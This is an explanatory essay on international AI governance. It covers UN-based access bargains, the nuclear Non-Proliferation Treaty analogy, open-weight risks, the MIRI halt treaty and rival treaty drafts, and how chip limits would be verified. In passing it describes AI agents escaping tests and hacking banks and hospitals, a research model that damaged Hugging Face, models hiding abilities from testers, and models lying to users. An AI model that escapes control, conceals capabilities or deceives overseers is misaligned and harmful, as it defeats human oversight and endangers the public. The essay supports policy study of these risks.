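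China and the United States are both offering their technology without asking customers to accept common limits. A country that can download a Chinese model or subscribe to an American one has less reason to accept limits in exchange for access through the UN. The UN would have to offer something better, such as access that neither supplier can withdraw.

Other governments were more favourable. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that his country wanted a single set of global standards, and Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later.

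### What other states want, and what they can offer

According to the Panel, 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, so the other 191 UN members have at most 10%. Stauffacher thinks most nations will reject any binding agreement that looks like the countries with the technology "pulling up the ladder behind them".

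Some also want more control over the AI they buy. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the summit that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" as a condition of any sale. A kill switch would work for a service Barbados had bought, but it would not stop an agent that escaped from a test in California, because Barbados would have no contract with the developer. To deal with such an escape, Barbados would need a warning from the American government and a rule that makes the developer liable across borders.

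States without frontier developers have less to trade. Most could not build a frontier model soon, so they give up little by promising not to build one without safeguards, and the United States and China will not offer much in return. They can also offer to regulate data centres on their territory. This offer could become more valuable if the two powers adopted strict safeguards, because a developer might then move its training to a country with cheap electricity and no rules. Securing such countries' help early would probably take fewer concessions than persuading them after they had come to depend on the developer's taxes.

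### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the usual model for exchanging access for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge.

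Stauffacher notes that many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of this bargain, and they have some good evidence. Article IV specifies no amount of help and no deadline. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pay for inspections mainly through compulsory contributions, but its technical cooperation fund depends on voluntary ones. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed a group to restrict nuclear sales, and the restrictions also affected states that had joined the treaty. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which has never joined the treaty.

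The exporters had reason to be cautious, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Article IV has also brought some benefits, including help with radiotherapy and crop breeding. But a government that had kept its promises for decades could fairly ask why it needed permission to buy equipment when India had received an exemption.

An AI agreement could avoid some of this resentment by specifying the help as precisely as the limits. For example, it could state how many hours of computing time a region will receive each year, and pay for them from the same compulsory budget as inspections. The frontier states would then have a reason to keep paying, because the inspections would stop if the money stopped.

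### Computing power, skills and testing

Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. Divided equally among 118 countries, this would give each about $25 million. If a chip costs $40,000 to buy and install, each country could afford 625 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one country about five years. Ten countries that pooled their money would need about six months.

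Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of this kind. A pool big enough for frontier training would itself need minimum safeguards, but most countries have no reason to train a model from scratch. Stauffacher recommends adapting open models to national languages, laws, farming and health care. Take an open model with 200 billion active parameters, and train it further on 10 billion tokens of text in a national language:

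6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

One country's 625 chips could do this in just over five hours. For many languages, finding 10 billion tokens of good text would be harder. Stauffacher also warns that donated hardware is useless without reliable power, an internet connection and engineers, so he wants development banks to pay for all of these together.

Testing capacity is probably the best thing frontier states can offer, because it helps both sides and adds very little danger. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by Gill. Safeguards designed abroad may also miss local kinds of misuse. The Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might use mobile money platforms in local languages. A funded centre in Nairobi could find such failures and report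 them to the developer and other governments. Its staff could also recognise an escaped agent on local networks.

Giving poorer countries a say in the rules costs even less. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund, like the one for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to help these countries attend the meetings.

### The open-weight dilemma

Open-weight models are the easiest form of access to provide, because any number of countries can copy one. Each country can keep sensitive data at home. The supplier also cannot cut off a country's access, which matters because the United States restricted foreign access to some frontier models in 2026. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and the Panel describes the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none", compared with "maximum but currently insufficient" for a closed model.

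The countries that gain most from open models may also be the most exposed to them. The Panel considers the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer means of limiting the damage. Delangue, however, told the Security Council that the biggest risk is an imbalance of power, including between attackers and defenders, and that open tools would spread control more widely. This is a good argument where defenders have the staff to use the tools, but it is much weaker for biological weapons, because a model that helps to design a pathogen gives a poor country no quick way to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

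Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models as public goods and also wants binding rules against extreme misuse. These goals are compatible only if someone decides which models are safe to release. Health advice, translation and teaching do not require a model that can break into a hardened network. Governments could therefore allow open release of models that pass tests for extreme risks. Testers would have to remove a model's safeguards and train it further before judging it, since anyone who downloads it can do the same.

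For a model that failed, a regional centre could hold the weights and let approved users run it there.

| | Developer's own servers | Regional centre | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the supplier cut a country off?** | Yes | Not easily, if the agreement forbids it | No |
| **Can sensitive data stay in the region?** | Only if the developer arranges it | Yes | Yes |
| **Can anyone withdraw a dangerous model?** | Yes | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights | No |

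Developers would be reluctant to hand over their most valuable models, and each centre would need strong protection against theft. Poorer countries might also object that they were getting older models for free but could use the newest ones only under supervision. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the same test applied to every developer and every country's users, including American and Chinese ones.

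### Universal membership and speed

The Panel's preliminary report appeared 22 months after states agreed to create the Panel. On cyber tasks, recent open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, according to AISI's figures. At that pace, open models could have caught up with an earlier frontier at least three times in those 22 months. The Stimson Center complains that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams. A two-day meeting once a year is too infrequent to set thresholds for models that change every few months.

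However, some parts of an agreement can work without every state. Minimum safeguards matter most in the few countries with frontier developers and large data centres, so a small group of states could start with those. A warning system needs almost every state to join because nobody can predict whose network an escaped agent will reach. Countries could join a UN list of emergency contacts without having an AI law or agreeing on compute thresholds or acceptable risk.

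The small group could also write the technical tests, if it paid for experts from a few non-frontier states to help from the start and asked the Panel to review the evidence behind each test. This might add some months. The Dialogue next meets in May 2027, about halfway through the year Guterres gave states to develop a framework, so a draft would have to be ready by then for most of the world to comment in time.

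## Treaties that would limit or halt AI development

A light-touch agreement lets developers keep building more capable models as long as they take precautions. Some researchers think no available precaution is good enough for superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They want states to stop anyone from building it until someone knows how to do so safely.

### Why precautions may not be enough

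Minimum safeguards depend on tests, but tests cannot yet certify a model as safe, as Britain's AI Security Institute has warned (cited in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). If a model does nothing dangerous in a test, the testers may have used the wrong prompt, or the model may be hiding its ability.

A collective response also doesn't help in the worst case. Governments can warn one another about an agent that has broken into a hospital's network and repair the damage afterwards, but they might never get the chance if a superintelligent system escaped and worked against people. A light-touch agreement also sets no limit on the speed of AI development, so the race continues.

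The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, and its governance team has now drafted a treaty to prevent its development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to make such a system safe. Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights or set those goals by hand. Developers still cannot reliably stop current models from lying to users, though this should be much easier than controlling a system smarter than its makers.

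Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything. By comparison, a nuclear reactor that ran for 40 years at the American limit for core damage risk would have about a 0.4% chance of core damage, which would not threaten the species. A government can reasonably doubt the 10% figure because it summarizes opinions rather than measurements, but even a 1% chance of extinction would justify drastic action.

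### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence but let people keep using existing AI. It starts with the United States and China because neither could halt progress alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

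The two countries would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto proposals from the technical body that runs the agreement. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The limits on training depend on compute:

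- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to inspection, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training, though the technical body can make exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

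The ceiling on further training of existing models is 10²³ FLOP. Training for many of these models has already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download some of them.

The main compute ceiling is one hundredth of the level at which the Global Compact's precautions would begin, and slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

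To enforce these limits, governments would track AI chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. It would then update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. To find undeclared clusters, governments would search sales records, look for unusual power use, interview people who build data centres and encourage whistleblowers.

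Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make new chips. This looks feasible because Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

Inspectors then have to check that nobody uses the declared chips for forbidden training. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. They could also require slow connections between chips. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow connections would prevent training while mostly leaving other uses unaffected. If the inspectors still cannot be sure, the owner must switch the chips off.

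The draft's restrictions on research are its most controversial part. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today, without breaking any limit on training. The draft would therefore have governments ban or monitor research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Governments would also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

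A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, other members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. These means seem to include sabotage or an attack, since the draft's notes mention that concentrating chips in known places would make them easier to disable. That threat may be credible against a small state, but much less so against the United States or China.

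The council would also have to approve challenge inspections, which are prompted by suspected cheating. Since it decides by consensus, either power could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on intelligence gathering. The draft partly allows for this by protecting each country's intelligence gathering.

The halt would last until researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims people intend. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

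### Two less drastic treaties

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed a range of proposals and then wrote their own, a conditional treaty that would let development continue unless audits found the risk unacceptable. Once a model passed a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and have the power to pause development. The existing network could not do this yet, because it has no such authority and China is not a member.

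The earlier proposals set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach the lowest in under 18 hours, so that threshold would cover many university projects. The EU already uses the highest.

It is also unclear which test result should trigger a pause. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests a randomised trial in which some non-experts work with the model and others work without it. Policymakers would find it hard to dismiss a large difference between the groups. But such trials are slow, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one for loss of control.

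Miotti and Wasil, who proposed one of the earlier treaties, would instead make developers prove that a model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, as it often is, this rule stops development, whereas development would continue if a regulator had to prove danger.

CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) proposes that states first sign a convention with general principles, shared objectives and a regular conference, then negotiate harder commitments in protocols on subjects such as safety, military AI and the sharing of AI's benefits. The safety protocol would come early because unsafe AI could cause severe harm, which even rivals have an interest in preventing.

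Under that protocol, a state could not allow anyone in territory it controls to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk. Restrictions on less risky systems would depend on the level of risk, and licences for moderately risky ones might require outside testing and protection against theft. A state that signed only the convention would be committing to very little.

| | MIRI draft agreement | Conditional treaty | CIGI framework convention |
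|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Superintelligence; training above 10²² FLOP, larger chip clusters and some research | Misuse and loss of control; models above a compute threshold | Global risks to safety; systems sorted into four tiers by estimated risk |
| **Safeguards** | Approval for medium-sized training runs, a ban on larger ones, limits on research | Audits of the model, security and management | Licences, then a joint laboratory, then prohibition |
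| **Response** | Pause or halt the training; sanctions, then disruption | Safety institutes can pause development | A new agency monitors states, and another body settles disputes |
| **Membership** | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | States whose safety institutes join the network | A core group first, eventually every state |

No government appears to have adopted any of the three proposals. The proposals respond to danger mainly by stopping the developer, whereas the Compact's 72-hour rule covers reporting what happened. A stricter treaty would still need a warning system, because even MIRI's draft allows existing models to stay in use, and some of those can already break into networks.

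### What inspectors can and cannot check

Large data centres are the easiest things to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The limit of 16 chips leaves some room for cheating. A developer with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But a state that secretly linked 100 such clusters, with chips worth about $50 million, could reach 10²⁴ in about a week if the slow connections between sites caused no delay. In practice they would slow training considerably, which is why the draft restricts research on training across multiple sites.

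Inspectors cannot count ideas or copies of a model, because someone can email a better training method or carry a model's stolen weights on a few drives. It is also hard to check how people use a running model. To find out whether it is helping to design its successor, an inspector might have to read its work, which could include trade secrets and private data.

This problem has grown since MIRI's team wrote the draft. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence research. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees, the leading companies now believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, a halt would also have to restrict how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect would require more invasive controls.

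A promise to test models is much easier to verify than a promise not to train them. Developers want to sell their models, so a foreign institute can usually repeat the tests after release and may well catch a company that lied. Inspectors checking a promise not to train have to establish that nobody trained a prohibited model on any chip anywhere, including undeclared ones.

The reward for cheating is different too. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if others catch it. Cheating does not pay if the chance of getting caught is at least

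*G* / (*G* + *L*).

Say *L* is 4 in both cases. Skipping a test saves a few weeks and is worth 1, so a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. A secret lead in superintelligence might be worth 16, and deterring that would take an 80% chance of detection. Inspectors would also have to detect the project early, because a government can take an untested model off the market but may be unable to stop a superintelligence that someone has already built.

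Promises to test models are harder to verify if they cover models that developers never release, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Outsiders would have to work inside the company or monitor its chips, so a light-touch agreement that covered unreleased models would need some of MIRI's methods.

Agreeing on verification can take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

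### The calls of 2026 to slow down or stop

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories when it appeared in July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,386 by November (Pielemeier, 2026, *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*). They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools for pacing would have to include much of the verification that MIRI's draft relies on.

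Anthropic's Dario Amodei made more specific proposals in the September essay. He asked companies to host outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. He also asked democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip controls.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for laws that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under such a limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own. But Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that safe AI is possible.

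Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the September essay, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. These facts are a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, but a weaker objection to a limit that governments set and outsiders check. Any slowdown may still benefit whichever company is ahead when it begins.

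Others have called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and strong public support for going ahead.

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Their conditions for lifting it include independent certification, disclosure of failed tests, criminal liability for executives, and a ban on systems that nobody can reliably control (text reproduced in Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026).

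This moratorium is stricter than MIRI's halt in one respect, because it would also stop companies from deploying and selling frontier models. It is meant to address fraud, surveillance and job losses as well as extreme risks. These broader aims may attract more supporters, but governments would have to settle many other disputes before they could lift the moratorium.

### Objections and replies

A long halt could lead to deaths that advanced AI would have prevented by curing diseases. Suppose a 20-year halt lowers the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 400 million lives on average. AI would have to prevent 20 million deaths a year over that period, about a third of all deaths, to save as many. If the halt lowers the risk by only half a point, it saves 40 million lives, and AI would have to prevent 2 million deaths a year. So people who agree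 about the benefits of AI can still disagree about a halt because they disagree about how much it would lower the risk. MIRI's draft would reduce this loss of life somewhat by allowing specialised medical AI.

A determined state might still evade the rules, and Scher and colleagues admit they cannot predict how well enforcement would work. However, a secret project would have few chips, could not recruit openly, and would risk exposure by informers, which should slow it down even if it does not stop it.

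The draft would also give governments new powers that they could abuse, by centralising chips and tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that on the current path, perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of a superintelligence. This reply only works if someone can control a superintelligence, and they argue elsewhere that nobody knows how. Their better answer is to keep the legal powers narrow, share them between several countries and open them to public scrutiny. Even then, states outside the council would have no vote on its decisions.

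Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies mainly to a halt by democracies alone. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear arms, with mutual limits and verification. Such a deal would not put China ahead. Scher and colleagues concede that it would reduce the United States' lead, although American companies could keep using better existing models. A halt might therefore appeal more to China, and less to the United States, than a light-touch agreement that preserves the American lead.

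The political obstacle is harder to overcome. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. The two governments have since agreed to set up an incident channel, but that falls far short of a halt.

### Whether a narrow agreement would grow or get in the way

MIRI's team do not expect states to adopt their draft all at once. They propose stages, starting with openness and confidence-building measures close to those in a light-touch agreement.

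The best precedent for this approach is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in the chemicals destroying it. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the main ones, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase them out. It helped that few companies made the chemicals, that substitutes were being developed, and that members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

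Nuclear testing is a less encouraging case. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests, which were hard to detect. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and pressure for a complete ban declined once the fallout did. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. States did not conclude a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

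AI resembles the ozone case in that few companies make the essential chips. But it has great military value, as nuclear tests did, and no substitute would give a state the same advantage. A light-touch agreement might prevent the most visible harms, such as attacks on hospitals, while companies keep working towards superintelligence. The public could then lose interest, as it did in underground nuclear tests. Supporters of the moratorium already complain that companies speed up again after each warning while governments keep discussing future rules.

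Delay would also make a halt harder to enforce. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient every year, then after five years a developer will need 1/243 as much compute for the same result. Work that now takes 16 H100 chips two years would take the same chips three days. Inspectors would have to search for much smaller clusters, and governments that had waited for trust to develop might no longer be able to verify a halt.

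A narrow agreement is more likely to grow into a stricter one if it includes some of what the stricter one would need. A register of AI chips and large data centres would be a fairly small burden on developers. Without one, governments could not verify a later limit, because tests and incident reports do not show where the chips are. States could also commit in advance to meet and consider limits if certain events occur, such as the development of a model that can do most of the work of designing its successor.

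The rules for changing the agreement also matter. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. The United States and China are unlikely to agree to let other countries outvote them, and under MIRI's consensus rule either could block any new limit. A treaty could instead lower its compute threshold every year unless both countries voted to keep it. Neither would sign such a clause today, probably because each would need the other's consent to keep the threshold at its old level.
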